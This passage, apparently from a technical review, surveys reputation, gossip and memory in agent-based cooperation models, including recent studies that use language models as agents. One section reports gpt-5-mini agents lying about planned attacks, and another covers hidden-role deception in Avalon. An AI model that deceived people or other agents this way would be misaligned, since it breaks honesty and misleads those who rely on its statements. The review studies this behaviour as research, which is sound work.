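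An agent can also ask others just before it acts and leave its stored score alone. Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization*, multiply each opinion by the asker's own score for the speaker. B's view counts as 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4 and D's as −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3, since praise from an enemy is a bad sign. With A's own +0.2 the total is −0.5, and the chance that A cooperates is

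1 / (1 + e^(−total / 0.2)),

or 8%. If A asks only its friends, the total is −0.2 and the chance 27%. Without asking anyone it would be 73%.

| Rule | A's stored score for C | What A does |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | +0.10 | Treats C as neutral |
| Distrust if either distrusts | Flagged as a cheat | Refuses or attacks C |
| Weighted mix, w = 0.8 | +0.41 or −0.30 | Depends on who spoke last |
| Weighted mix, w = 0.2 | +0.17 or +0.12 | Treats C as mildly friendly |
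| Asking friends and enemies | +0.20 | Cooperates 8% of the time |
| Asking friends only | +0.20 | Cooperates 27% of the time |

Gross and De Dreu's printed formula doesn't match their example probabilities, which matters to anyone programming the last two rules. The formula includes C among the agents consulted and fixes every agent's opinion of itself at 1, so A's own score enters the sum twice. The two chances would then be 18% and 50%. The examples count A's score only once.

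Under the first three rules, A stores a mixture of its own experience and hearsay and later passes it on. B may then hear its own complaint back from A and take it as confirmation. A program can prevent this by having each agent keep separate records of first-hand experience and hearsay for each partner. Agents may share the first-hand record with others, but they use the hearsay record only in their own decisions.

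### Fighting over food

One of the oldest tests of gossip among aggressive agents uses a model that Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi published in 1995. *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms* (Hales, 2002) gives the full rules. Fifty agents and 25 food items share a grid of 10 by 10 cells whose opposite edges join. Agents start with 40 units of energy and die at zero. Moving uses 1 unit, and eating a food item adds 20. Whenever an agent eats an item, a new one appears in a random cell.

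An agent has to pick up and prepare food before eating it, and a neighbour with no free food nearby may attack in the meantime. An attack costs both sides 4 units, and the attacker gets the food only if it has more energy than its victim. The agents follow one of three strategies:

- Blind agents attack any neighbour that holds food.
- Strategic agents attack only neighbours that are no stronger than themselves.
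- Norm followers attack only neighbours that are no stronger and do not own the food they hold.

The owner of a food item is whichever agent was nearest when it appeared. The norm followers' restraint is the possession norm.

A population of norm followers did best, with a strength of 5,585 and 3,018 attacks per run. An all-strategic population had a strength of 4,727 and 4,634 attacks, and an all-blind population had a strength of 4,287 and 9,235 attacks. Hales describes strength as the total energy the agents hold at the end, but half a population has about the same strength as a whole one, so the figure must be an average or scaled to group size.

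Strategic agents exploited norm followers in a population split equally between the two, so modellers call the strategic agents cheaters. Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998) then gave norm followers a memory. A norm follower attacked while eating its own food flagged the attacker and stopped applying the possession norm to it. In a further version, norm followers also copied the flags of any neighbours they had not flagged, which is the "distrust if either distrusts" rule. The first row of the table comes from the 1995 model.

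| What norm followers know | Their strength | Cheaters' strength | Their attacks | Cheaters' attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,634 | 5,897 | 2,034 | 3,168 |
| Their own experience | 3,764 | 5,973 | 1,284 | 3,142 |
| Their own experience and gossip | 4,734 | 4,968 | 2,031 | 2,417 |

Private memory made norm followers stronger without weakening the cheaters. Gossip nearly closed the remaining gap, mostly by moving energy from cheaters to norm followers, who gained 970 points while cheaters lost 1,005. The two groups' total attacks did not fall (4,426 without gossip and 4,448 with it) because norm followers attacked more as they learned of more cheaters.

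Gossip helps because norm followers can learn who cheats from each other's experience. With 25 agents on each side, norm followers that rely on private memory suffer up to 25 × 25 = 625 attacks before each of them knows every cheater. If they share what they learn, 25 attacks can be enough. Castelfranchi and colleagues report that without gossip norm followers never kept up with cheaters, even when the grid was very crowded.

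### Judging whole groups

Hales took the saving further and let one attack discredit a whole group. He divided the 50 agents into fixed groups that everyone could recognise, as if each agent wore a colour, and norm followers flagged colours instead of individuals. He ran each version 100 times, in a rebuilt program whose agents act one at a time, which gave cheaters a somewhat larger lead to begin with. These are the results with gossip:

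| What norm followers flag | Norm followers' strength | Cheaters' strength |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 3,880 | 4,317 |
| Ten groups filled at random | 3,820 | 4,286 |
| Ten uniform groups | 4,370 | 3,906 |
| Two uniform groups | 4,559 | 3,730 |
| Two groups, after one agent from each swapped places | 3,993 | 4,146 |

In a uniform group, either all members cheat or none do, so the first attack by any member warns norm followers about the rest, including cheaters that have not yet attacked anyone. Norm followers still needed gossip to do better than the cheaters. Without it, they trailed by 3,416 to 4,767 with ten uniform groups and by 3,960 to 4,281 with two.

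Randomly filled groups gave no such advantage, because nearly all of them contained a cheater. The chance that five agents drawn from this population are all norm followers is about 2.5%. Eventually almost every group had a flag, and norm followers ended up treating everyone the way strategic agents do.

With only two groups, a single swap causes the same collapse. The cheater that moved in among 24 norm followers soon attacks somebody, and the victim flags the whole group. The victim then ignores the possession norm when it meets the other 23, and those it attacks flag its group. Since agents can't remove flags, each mistaken flag leads to more, until nobody respects possession.

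Norm followers were still slightly better off after the swap than when they flagged individuals, but by then they had largely stopped following the norm and so no longer suffered the losses that came with it.

Permanent flags do no harm when agents in this model flag individuals. Cheaters never reform, and a norm follower attacks a food owner only if it has already flagged that owner, so every individual flag is correct. Group flags can be wrong, but Hales did not test flags that agents could revise. Agents could instead count each group's good and bad acts and use the corrected proportion described earlier. If an agent saw 25 acts by a group's members and one was a theft, the group would score (24 + 1) / (25 + 2) = 0.93 and keep its good reputation. Agents would then have to record when a neighbour left their food alone, which Hales's agents do not do.

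In later models, stereotypes compete with other ways of judging. According to *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026), earlier work found that stereotypes can help or hinder cooperation, depending on how agents share reputations. Stereotyping may also spread when it reduces cooperation across the population.

### Tit-for-tat players that compare lists

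Hižak and colleagues place forgetful tit-for-tat players among agents that always defect, and the tit-for-tat players can also gossip. When two gossiping players meet, each adds the other's marked traitors to its own list. Hižak and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that trusting a cheat is worse than wrongly avoiding an honest agent.

In small groups, players who gossiped caught up with the defectors four times faster than players who didn't, and in large groups up to forty times faster. Hižak and colleagues therefore suggest that gossip lets cooperation survive in groups larger than about 160, the limit they estimated for players without gossip.

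The rule carries little risk in this model because all the marked agents really are defectors. It also weakens forgetting, because a player that loses a mark can copy it back from the next player it meets that still has it. Each copy has a half-life of 800 steps, or an average lifetime of about 1,150. By a rough calculation, a mark survives in a large group if players meet one another more often than once in that average lifetime. If cooperators sometimes defected by mistake, a false accusation could persist in the same way, long after the player that made it had forgotten it.

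Agents can also share only positive opinions. In Vasellini, Cecconi and Mocenni (2024), *Private list sharing leads to cooperation and central hubs emergence in ABM*, 100 agents keep private lists of agents that have cooperated with them. A listed agent gains a point for cooperating and loses one for defecting, but its score never falls below zero. Agents recommend the highest-scoring agents on their lists to partners they rate above average, and each recommendation adds one point, the same as an act of cooperation. The average probability of cooperation ended at 0.214 when agents always chose partners at random and 0.648 when they chose from their lists 70% of the time. At 90% it fell to 0.619, perhaps because agents met too few new partners.

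In most runs one agent ended up on everyone's list and earned far more than the others. Vasellini and colleagues compare such hubs to governments and leave the question of why they arise to future work. The scoring rule may be part of the reason. Agents share their lists at every time step, so if ten of A's contacts recommend an agent, it gains ten points with A per step without doing anything new, and it loses only one point by defecting against A. A modeller can avoid this by counting each speaker's recommendation only once.

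### How far gossip should travel

Modellers must also decide how many agents hear each opinion. Without gossip, agents hold the private opinions that make stern judging fail, and with unlimited gossip they in effect share one public label, as *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) notes. In Giardini and Vilone's *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* (2016), cooperation required a large quantity of gossip, and dividing agents into groups reduced the damage from errors in passing it on.

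In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) varied how far gossip spreads. Their agents learn by trial and error, average their opinions with those of everyone within a set distance, and receive a bonus or penalty at each step based on their own reputation. In a prisoner's dilemma with 15 agents, they cooperated in about 95% of rounds at every distance tested, and hardly ever without reputation. Each agent played four others per round in constantly changing groups, so it soon had first-hand experience of most of the population and little to learn from gossip.

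How widely agents shared opinions mattered more in Harvest, a game in which ten agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from play. Apples grow back more slowly as fewer remain, and not at all once a patch is empty. Firing at another agent damages the shooter's reputation unless the target has a bad reputation. Without reputation, agents stripped the patches and collected about 50 apples each. With it, they collected more than 110 even when they kept their opinions to themselves, so most of the gain came from the reputation bonus, not gossip.

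Sharing opinions with everybody raised the harvest further and led agents to aim the beam more often at those with bad reputations. It also made the harvest less equal and the group slightly less peaceful. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for everyone and had little chance to recover. When agents shared opinions only with those nearby, they kept most of the gains without this drawback. The averaging rule may add to the problem, because agents see others in one of two colours, depending on whether their opinion of them is below zero. An agent whose rating has been averaged up to −0.1 therefore looks the same as one rated −0.9.

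### Faked scores

In the simulations described so far, all gossip is truthful. Lozano, Antonioni and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment*, simulated agents that can pay to appear more cooperative than they are. They based the model on a laboratory experiment with seven groups of 20 people. Each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours in a network and displays an index from 0 to 5, the number of times it cooperated in the last five rounds. Agents use this index to decide which links to cut and which to accept. An agent can spend 4 points to raise its displayed index by one for a single round.

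Half of the agents were cheaters, which defected outright 30% of the time and bought points whenever their index fell below their neighbours' average. The others bought points in a quarter of such cases. The displayed index settled about half a point above the true one. The pattern was the same with 20, 500 and 1,000 agents, although larger groups fluctuated less.

Lozano and colleagues chose the parameters to match the experiment, so the half-point gap is not an independent finding. The model almost guarantees the new result, that group size made no difference, because each agent reacts only to the indices of its neighbours and of agents that offer it a link. Agents also ignore payoffs when making decisions, so the model cannot show how many points faking must take from them before they stop. A cooperating neighbour is worth 7 points per round to a cooperator and 10 to a defector, so an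 agent gains by faking a point if this wins or keeps one such neighbour.

### Lies in conversation

Agents can also lie about one another. In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2021), agents only talk, and only about how honest someone is. An agent stores its opinion of another as two numbers, roughly how many honest and dishonest statements it believes the other has made. Each agent lies with a fixed frequency, praising friends and criticizing enemies. Its friends are the agents that have recently spoken better of it than most others have. To lie, an agent takes what it thinks the listener already believes and shifts it slightly. Liars blush in one lie out of ten, which reveals the lie.

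Enßlin and colleagues compared several kinds of listener by having three agents, which told the truth 27%, 80% and 97% of the time, hold the same sequence of conversations in each run. Listeners that ignored what others said and watched only for blushes learned slowly, but ranked the three agents' honesty correctly. Uncritical listeners, which weighed a message by the speaker's reputation, learned much faster. However, they became very confident in an estimate of the second agent's honesty that was too low, and the second agent came to believe this estimate too, even though it knew when it had lied. Enßlin and colleagues call this an echo chamber.

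Exaggeration also easily misleads uncritical listeners, because a more extreme message changes their opinion more without reducing their trust in it. In a simpler program, the listener adds the speaker's evidence to its own, weighted by trust. Suppose A holds one honest and three dishonest statements against B, a corrected proportion of 0.33. B now claims to have made a thousand honest statements, and A trusts the claim only 10%. A adds 100 to its count of honest statements and now rates B 0.96. If the program limits each message to the weight of one statement before applying trust, B's rating rises only to 0.34.

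Critical listeners distrust messages that differ greatly from what they already believe, which protects them from wild claims but also makes them resist surprising truths. In the example run, the most honest agent took until step 291 to accept that the least honest one was unreliable, while an uncritical listener accepted it at step 150. These comparisons rest on single runs, and Enßlin and colleagues warn that small changes can alter such a run completely.

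The agents also lose information by storing each opinion separately. If B and C accuse each other of lying, a listener should conclude that they cannot both be honest. The listener can't store that conclusion, so it can only lower its opinion of one or both. *Simulating Reputation Dynamics and Their Manipulation*, a 2023 follow-up, attributes the agents' vulnerability to deception largely to this kind of compression. According to *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, it remains unsettled how real groups keep cooperating when some gossip is dishonest.

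### Friends, enemies and closed groups

Opinions can divide a population even if nobody lies. Gross and De Dreu give their agents no group labels and start them all with neutral opinions, so cooperation and defection are equally likely in early encounters. An agent raises its score for a partner by 0.3 after mutual cooperation and lowers it by 0.3 when the partner defects. Before each encounter, agents ask all the others for their opinions.

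Some agents, called Heider agents after the psychologist Fritz Heider, listen to the opinions of both friends and enemies. A population of these agents split into two hostile camps in 93% of runs and formed a single cooperative group in the other 7%. Agents that listened only to friends formed many small communities whose members cooperated only with each other. All the agents in each population followed the same rule, so chance in the first encounters decided which group each agent joined.

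Gross and De Dreu then let strategies spread according to payoffs and added agents that always defect. The population went through cycles. Agents that listened to friends built small communities, and Heider agents merged these into larger ones. Defectors then exploited the Heider agents until cooperation collapsed, and small communities of friends formed again.

Heider agents fail because they treat the enemy of an enemy as a friend. Suppose A has three friends and six enemies, and all ten, including A, rate a defector at −1. The friends' opinions contribute −3 and the enemies' +6. Even if A's own −1 counts twice, the total is +1, and A cooperates with the defector more than 99% of the time. If A asked only its friends, it would almost certainly refuse to cooperate.

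Increasing the agents' memory raised the frequency of the cycles from 6 per thousand generations, when agents could store opinions of a third of the population, to 24, when they could store opinions of everyone.

Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations*, asked what agents should do when their own experience conflicts with others' opinions. If an agent's experience favours cooperating and the others advise against it, the agent cooperates with probability p. In the opposite case, it cooperates with probability q. When agents mostly followed others (p = 0.2, q = 0.8), the cycles of division and collapse continued. When they mostly followed their own experience (p = 0.8, q = 0.2), defectors rarely invaded, but cooperation stayed low.

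Cooperation was high and stable when both probabilities were 0.8, meaning agents usually cooperated if either source recommended it. Agents that listened only to friends then took over the population. Cooperating on either recommendation is nearly the reverse of the rule that worked for Hižak and colleagues, whose players both distrust anyone that either of them distrusts. In their model every accusation is correct, so caution has no drawback. In Cavaliere and colleagues' model, cooperators often become enemies by chance, and an agent that believes every bad opinion never learns which of its enemies would have cooperated.

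## Using language models as the agents

In the simulations described so far, the modeller wrote the rule that turns a record into an action. Younger's agents, for example, attack when a tally falls below a threshold. Some modellers now let a language model choose the action instead. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a given text. At each turn, the simulation writes the agent's situation into a prompt, sends it to the model and reads the action from the reply.

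The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an agent remembers a theft only if the program includes it in the prompt again. The modeller therefore decides how much of the past to include, and in what form. The model's output, rather than a rule in the code, determines how much the theft counts against the thief.

### A window of past rounds

The simplest text memory is a window, a list of the last few rounds. Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, gave one to each of 100 agents on a square whose opposite edges join. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash made every decision. At each step, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma with everyone within a set distance, and nearer neighbours counted for more. It also chose where to move, so it could walk away from a defector.

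The prompt contains the payoffs, an instruction to maximise the agent's total, five personality scores, and each neighbour's position and current move. When memory is on, it also lists the last one, two or three rounds with each neighbour, including both moves and the agent's payoff. The program flips 3% of moves at random.

| Rounds remembered per neighbour | Cooperation, with personalities | Cooperation, without personalities | Tone about the past, whole run | Tone about the past, first 30 steps |
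|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% | +0.60 | +0.49 |
| 1 | 26% | 83% | +0.06 | +0.24 |
| 2 | 14% | 75% | −0.02 | +0.21 |
| 3 | 8% | 51% | −0.24 | −0.09 |

Agents with personalities formed large, stable clusters when they had no memory, with an average of 17.6 neighbours. When they remembered three rounds, they scattered and averaged 2.5 neighbours. Leaving out the personality scores made this decline smaller but did not eliminate it. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that agents with disagreeable or anxious personalities start the distrust, which then spreads through memory.

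The last two columns come from the short reasons the model wrote with each decision. Hishiki and colleagues picked out the sentences that mention the past and had a separate program rate their tone from −1 to +1. They conclude that the model reads a longer history more negatively. A population of defectors would give any agent unpleasant things to recall, so they repeated the analysis on the first 30 steps and found the same decline in tone. But agents with a longer memory may already have met more defection by then, so the check weakens this objection without ruling it out. A cleaner test would give the model prepared histories of different lengths with the same share of defections.

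The drop from 90% to 26% is also odd because the prompt lists each neighbour's current move even without memory, so one remembered round adds little evidence about a neighbour in range. It does add a payoff, which in this game is negative whenever the neighbour defected, and the model may be reacting to those losses.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied the memory window from 0 to 80 rounds and tested seven openly available models in four games. The games were the prisoner's dilemma; a public goods game, in which players pay into a shared pot; a trust game, in which one player invests and the other may share the returns; and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by undercutting the other's price. Two or three copies of the same model played one another repeatedly, with a 99% chance after each round that the game would continue, up to 500 rounds. If the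 program really applied that chance, the average game lasted about 99 rounds, so an 80-round window held most of a typical game.

In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the window grew. Google's Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51% of the time in the trust game with a window of two rounds and 9.5% with a window of 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more. Most of the decline was outside the prisoner's dilemma, where five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round at every window length from 1 to 80.

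This seems to contradict Hishiki and colleagues, who also used a prisoner's dilemma. The results probably differ because the windows contained different histories. When two copies of a model both begin by cooperating, they fill the window with cooperation, and a longer record of it gives neither a reason to defect. In the other simulation, about half of the agents started as defectors, and random flips kept adding new defections to everyone's list.

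To test whether content mattered, Liu and colleagues kept an 80-round window in the trust game but replaced 78 of the rounds with invented ones in which both sides cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, though the recovery was smaller when they left in more real rounds. A long prompt was therefore not enough to cause the collapse.

Agents that remembered two rounds were also paired with agents that remembered 80. The long-memory agent cooperated less than its partner, by 28 percentage points for Meta's Llama-4-Scout. In a three-player game, a single long-memory agent could lower the whole group's payoff.

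Asking the model to reason in writing before acting often reduced cooperation. In the game where reasoning hurt cooperation most, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time with an 80-round window if it gave only its decision, and 6.9% if it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues observe that the written reasoning often lists past defections, which may make retaliation easier to justify. Suspicious words were about as common with long windows as with short ones, but words about trust and sustained cooperation were rarer with long windows. A falling tone of the kind Hishiki and colleagues measured could therefore come from a model mentioning the future less, rather than from growing resentment.

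To test that idea, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from only the public goods game. With an 80-round window, its cooperation in the trust game rose from 35% to 100%. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. They concede that their design makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Opinions in the model's own words

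A program can also ask the model to write down what it thinks of the other agents and give it that text later. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) used this method with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in Avalon, a party game of hidden loyalties. In the five-player version, three good players try to complete missions while two evil players, who know each other's roles, try to sabotage them. A leader proposes a team for each mission and everyone votes on it.

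After each game all roles are revealed, and every agent writes an assessment of its own play and a remark about each other player. In later games it sees its last three self-assessments and all its remarks. Over 50 games with the same five players, agents cited earlier games 105 times in discussion. Ellawela ranked the players by how many positive descriptions they had received by game 20. In the games that followed, the top two got 150 places on mission teams, 46% more than the bottom two, who got 103. The difference was still 38% when Ellawela excluded the places that leaders gave themselves.

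It is unclear what these reputations reflected. All five agents ran on the same model, and the program assigned roles at random for each game, so a player's loyalty in game 20 did not help predict its loyalty in game 21. In game 35, one agent warned that relying on past games was a trap if a trusted player had since turned evil. A player could have gained a good reputation from a lucky run of good roles, or from habits that its own notes reinforced. The players also kept the same names in every game. Alice had the best reputation and Eve the worst, and a model might prefer a name that comes first in a list, or distrust one that cryptography textbooks give to an eavesdropper. Rotating the names between games would show whether this matters.

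Memory may have helped the good side. Evil won 80% of 60 five- to ten-player games without memory and 67% of 60 matching games with it. That difference of eight games could be due to chance.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system that combines written opinions with numerical scores. After each encounter, an agent writes a sentence about its partner and gives a score from −1 to 1. After the next encounter, it receives the old opinion and the new event, then rewrites the sentence and the score. Agents do the same for their own reputation, meaning how they believe others see them. They can gossip, and after each encounter they decide whether to keep the partner or cut the tie.

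Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini, some prosocial and some selfish at the start, played three games, with five runs of each. The table shows the cooperation rate over the last five rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Joining an energy-saving programme | Honouring an investment deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
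| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little to direct experience, perhaps because about 90% of it was positive in the one game where Ren and colleagues measured this. Removing reputations changed the results, but it also removed other things. An agent without reputations is no longer asked what others think of it, and that question may by itself prompt a model to behave well. Ren and colleagues did not test self-assessment without others' opinions, or others' opinions with fixed partners.

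Written gossip contributed more in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, where agents see only the encounters they take part in. One part of each agent writes messages about what the agent witnessed, and another chooses actions based on the agent's private experience and the public history of messages. Replacing the messages with a good-or-bad signal lost some of the benefit. Agents could also discount false reports by comparing gossip with their own experience.

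### A summary of who keeps their word

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), twenty gpt-5-mini agents play a game on a fixed network, each with about five neighbours. They build industry and weapons, may attack one neighbour per turn, and announce their next attack. Industry and weapons use up a shared environment, and everyone loses if it runs out. With memory switched on, each agent sees a summary of how often each neighbour's announcements matched its later actions.

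Memory reduced the share of runs ending in extinction from 13% to 0%. This result is weaker than it looks, because the percentages fit four extinctions in 30 runs against none in 30, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in nine. When the prompt did not mention lying, memory raised the share of the environment left at the end from 40% to 54% and the share of surviving agents from 26% to 32%. When the prompt permitted lying, these shares rose from 46% to 61% and from 40% to 47%, respectively.

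Memory hardly changed the number of attacks or the overall rate of lying, which was 44% without permission to lie and 65% with it. It did reduce the rarest kind of lie, promising peace and then attacking, which made up at most about 2% of announcements. Most lies were threats that the agent did not carry out or attacks on a different target from the one announced.

The summary may have been too coarse to do more. An agent that makes empty threats and one that breaks promises of peace can have the same record of truthfulness, though only the second is dangerous to trust. A neighbour deciding whether to arm itself would need to know which kind of lie the agent tells.

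### Reputation against repeated play

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reputation with direct experience in the same four games as Liu and colleagues. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played against one another, each instructed to maximise its own points. In the repeated version, agents kept the same partners and saw the last three rounds. In the reputation versions, partners changed at random every round, and an agent saw what its new partner had recently done to others. After each round there was an 80% chance of another.

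On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates, agents scored 0.07 in a single game, 0.59 with repeated play and 0.32 with reputation. They scored 0.23 when they also saw the histories of their partner's past partners, the second-order information that the stricter judging rules need. The uncertainty on both reputation scores is at least 0.1, so the extra information may have had no effect, but it clearly did not help.

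The models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. The good record may not be the cause, because partners without a history exist only in the first round, before anyone has defected. By the time an agent meets a partner that has cooperated, it has usually played at least one round with someone else and may have become warier of everybody. Comparing the two kinds of partner within the same round would require giving some agents a blank record later in the game, which Tewolde and colleagues did not do. Agents did use their partners' records, since they defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected.

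In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better with a shorter history, which agrees with Liu and colleagues. It also worked better when the game was less likely to continue. Theory predicts the opposite, because a good reputation matters less to an agent with fewer rounds ahead. One simple explanation is that cooperation declines as the game goes on. Games last 3.3 rounds on average at a 70% chance of continuing and ten at 90%, so the more cooperative early rounds would make up a larger share of the shorter games.

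de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, set a stated reputation against actual behaviour. Before a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, the prompt described the partner as cooperative, competitive or unknown, supposedly on the basis of a questionnaire. The partner then followed a scripted strategy that was either generous or exploitative. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 62% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 42% with those described as competitive. They cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones.

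The models mostly corrected for a misleading reputation label once they had evidence of their own, but the label's effect could last. After 19 rounds with a generous partner, Gemini 3 always cooperated in the final round if the partner had a good reputation, but not always if it had a bad one. Claude 4.6 always cooperated in that round and GPT-5.2 always defected, whatever the label.

### Why the results disagree

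| Study | What the agent sees | Can it leave a partner? | Effect of more memory or reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hishiki and colleagues | Up to 3 rounds per neighbour, with payoffs | Yes, by moving | Cooperation collapses |
| Liu and colleagues | Up to 80 rounds | No | Cooperation falls in 18 of 28 cases |
| Tewolde and colleagues | 3 rounds of the partner's dealings | No, partners change at random | Modest gain, smaller with longer histories |
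| Ren and colleagues | A sentence and a score | Yes, by cutting ties | Cooperation rises from under 20% to over 85% |
| Bhandary and colleagues | A summary of truthfulness | No | Fewer extinctions, as many attacks |
| Ellawela | Accumulated remarks | Partly, through team choice | Favourites get more team places |

The freedom to leave a partner may explain why reputation helped much more in Ren and colleagues' simulations than in Tewolde and colleagues'. A defector whose partners leave has no one left to exploit, unless it keeps meeting new partners at random. But Hishiki and colleagues also let agents leave defectors, and in their simulations memory ended cooperation. So if the freedom to leave does help, it does so only in combination with something else.

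The form of the record may matter. Hishiki and colleagues' agents read a list of moves and losses. Ren and colleagues' agents read an opinion that the model had already formed, after a prompt about reputation. Tewolde and colleagues told agents to maximise their own points and showed them bare lists of actions. Their payoffs also gave a smaller benefit for cooperation. In their prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and its partner gains 2, while most of the indirect reciprocity models described earlier use a benefit of 5.

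Language models also differ from one another. Hishiki and colleagues cite one experiment in which GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection, and another in which language models were unusually generous. In Liu and colleagues' public goods game with an 80-round window, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 4%, with the same prompts. Nobody has yet tested one model in the same game with a raw list, a score and a written opinion, each with and without the freedom to leave. Until someone does, the explanations above remain guesses, and modellers should treat the choice of language model as a parameter to vary.

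### What to put in the prompt

The program should keep a full log of each agent's memories outside the prompt, recording when each event happened, the two agents involved, what each did, and whether the agent remembering it experienced, saw or heard about it. The modeller can then rerun the simulation with a different kind of summary generated from the log. If the model rewrites an agent's opinion after each event, as in RepuNet, each version builds on the last, so an exaggeration can persist after the event behind it has dropped out of the prompt.

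A single score gives the modeller the most control. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) calculates a score in a separate step before play and shows agents only that number, so they cannot form their own theory of the partner from the underlying events. The modeller decides what each event is worth, and the agents choose only how to respond to the total. However, a single score loses detail, which is also what made Bhandary and colleagues' summary ambiguous. A short line of counts and dates, such as "helped you 7 times, stole from you once, 40 days ago", is a compromise. It stays the same length however long the two agents have known each other, and it shows how much evidence there is.

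Richer memory can also change behaviour without improving results. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (2026), giving agents a memory of their peers changed which peers they consulted but did not make their answers detectably more accurate. The paper also describes a method by Abdurahman and colleagues that condenses a partner's history into a profile of warmth and competence and reuses it in a different game. Such a profile would suit simulations in which agents meet in several roles.

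### Making forgetting explicit

A window is a crude forgetting rule, because an event counts in full until it drops out. A long window also has the same weakness as a permanent cheater flag. If 3% of moves are accidental defections, a steady cooperator has a 9% chance of at least one defection in its last three rounds and a 91% chance in its last 80. With a long window, a model that reacts strongly to any defection on the list will therefore punish nearly everyone.

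None of the studies above uses exponential fading of memories, but a program can apply it before writing the prompt. The program can calculate a faded score as described earlier, or list individual events and drop each one when its weight falls below a cutoff. With a retention factor of 0.97 per round and a cutoff of 0.25, an event disappears after 46 rounds. Telling the model to let old grudges go is a poor substitute, because the modeller would not know how fast the agents forgot, and the instruction might make them more cooperative even towards partners that had just attacked them.

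### A grudge or an effect of the prompt

An agent holds a grudge if it treats a partner worse because of what that partner did. A language model can appear to hold a grudge for other reasons. It may follow a list of defections with another defection because it is continuing the pattern in the text, or it may be reacting to the length of the prompt, the order of names or the word "defect".

Liu and colleagues' invented rounds rule out prompt length as the explanation, but not imitation, since a model that copies the pattern of its prompt would also become kinder after reading 78 rounds of cooperation. Distinguishing imitation from a response to how the agent itself was treated requires a version in which the prompt describes the same injuries as happening to someone else.

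| Change to the prompt | If the agent holds a grudge | If the prompt itself is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute the same defections to an absent agent | Cooperation with the present partner recovers | Cooperation stays low |
| Add unrelated text of the same length as the history | Nothing changes | Cooperation may fall |
| Swap the agents' names or their order | The grudge follows the offender | It stays with the name or position |
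| Replace "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels | Little changes | Cooperation may shift |

A partial recovery in the first test could reflect general caution, imitation or both, because an agent that has suffered many defections might reasonably trust strangers less. Listing defections between two other agents, in which the agent lost nothing, would help to separate these explanations.

These tests work best on single decisions, because in a full simulation one extra defection changes every later prompt, and a small effect of wording can grow into a collapse of cooperation. The modeller can save the prompts from a few dozen points in a run, change each one in the ways listed, and run each version 100 times. The margin of error on each cooperation rate is then at most about ten percentage points, which is enough to detect effects as large as those in Hishiki and colleagues' simulation,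 where a single remembered round cut cooperation by 64 points.

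## Testing whether memory produces the result

A modeller can edit a saved prompt to see what one decision depends on, or remove a mechanism and rerun the whole simulation to see how the results change. The second method, called ablation, is necessary because groups can behave as if their members remembered one another when they don't. In *An Individual-Oriented Model on the Emergence of Support in Fights*, Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez (2012) simulated agents that supported one another in fights and received support in return, although none of them kept a record of past support. The pattern came from where agents stood in the group, which risks they avoided and their tendency to join fights nearby.

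### A ladder of ablations

A hypothetical simulated village has 50 agents, ten of which steal whenever they can. The other 40 keep a social score for every other agent, sharing food with anyone at zero or above and refusing everyone else. The scores fade over time, and agents gossip. Strategies that earn more become more common from one generation to the next. After many generations, 80% of meetings still end in sharing, and the modeller attributes this to memory. Five altered versions of the simulation test that claim.

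| Version | Change to the program | If sharing stays near 80% | If sharing collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Every score is always 0 | Something else sustains sharing, such as who lives near whom | Memory may matter, or the behaviour that replaced it may be to blame |
| Stored but not used | Agents update scores and gossip, but act as if every score were 0 | Keeping records has a side effect that sustains sharing | Agents have to act on their records |
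| Shuffled | An agent acts on its score for a random other agent | General wariness is enough | Agents need to know whom to refuse |
| No forgetting | The retention factor is 1 | Fading is unnecessary in runs of this length | Fading repairs mistaken or outdated grudges |
| No gossip | Agents never exchange scores | First-hand experience is enough | Agents meet too seldom to learn for themselves |

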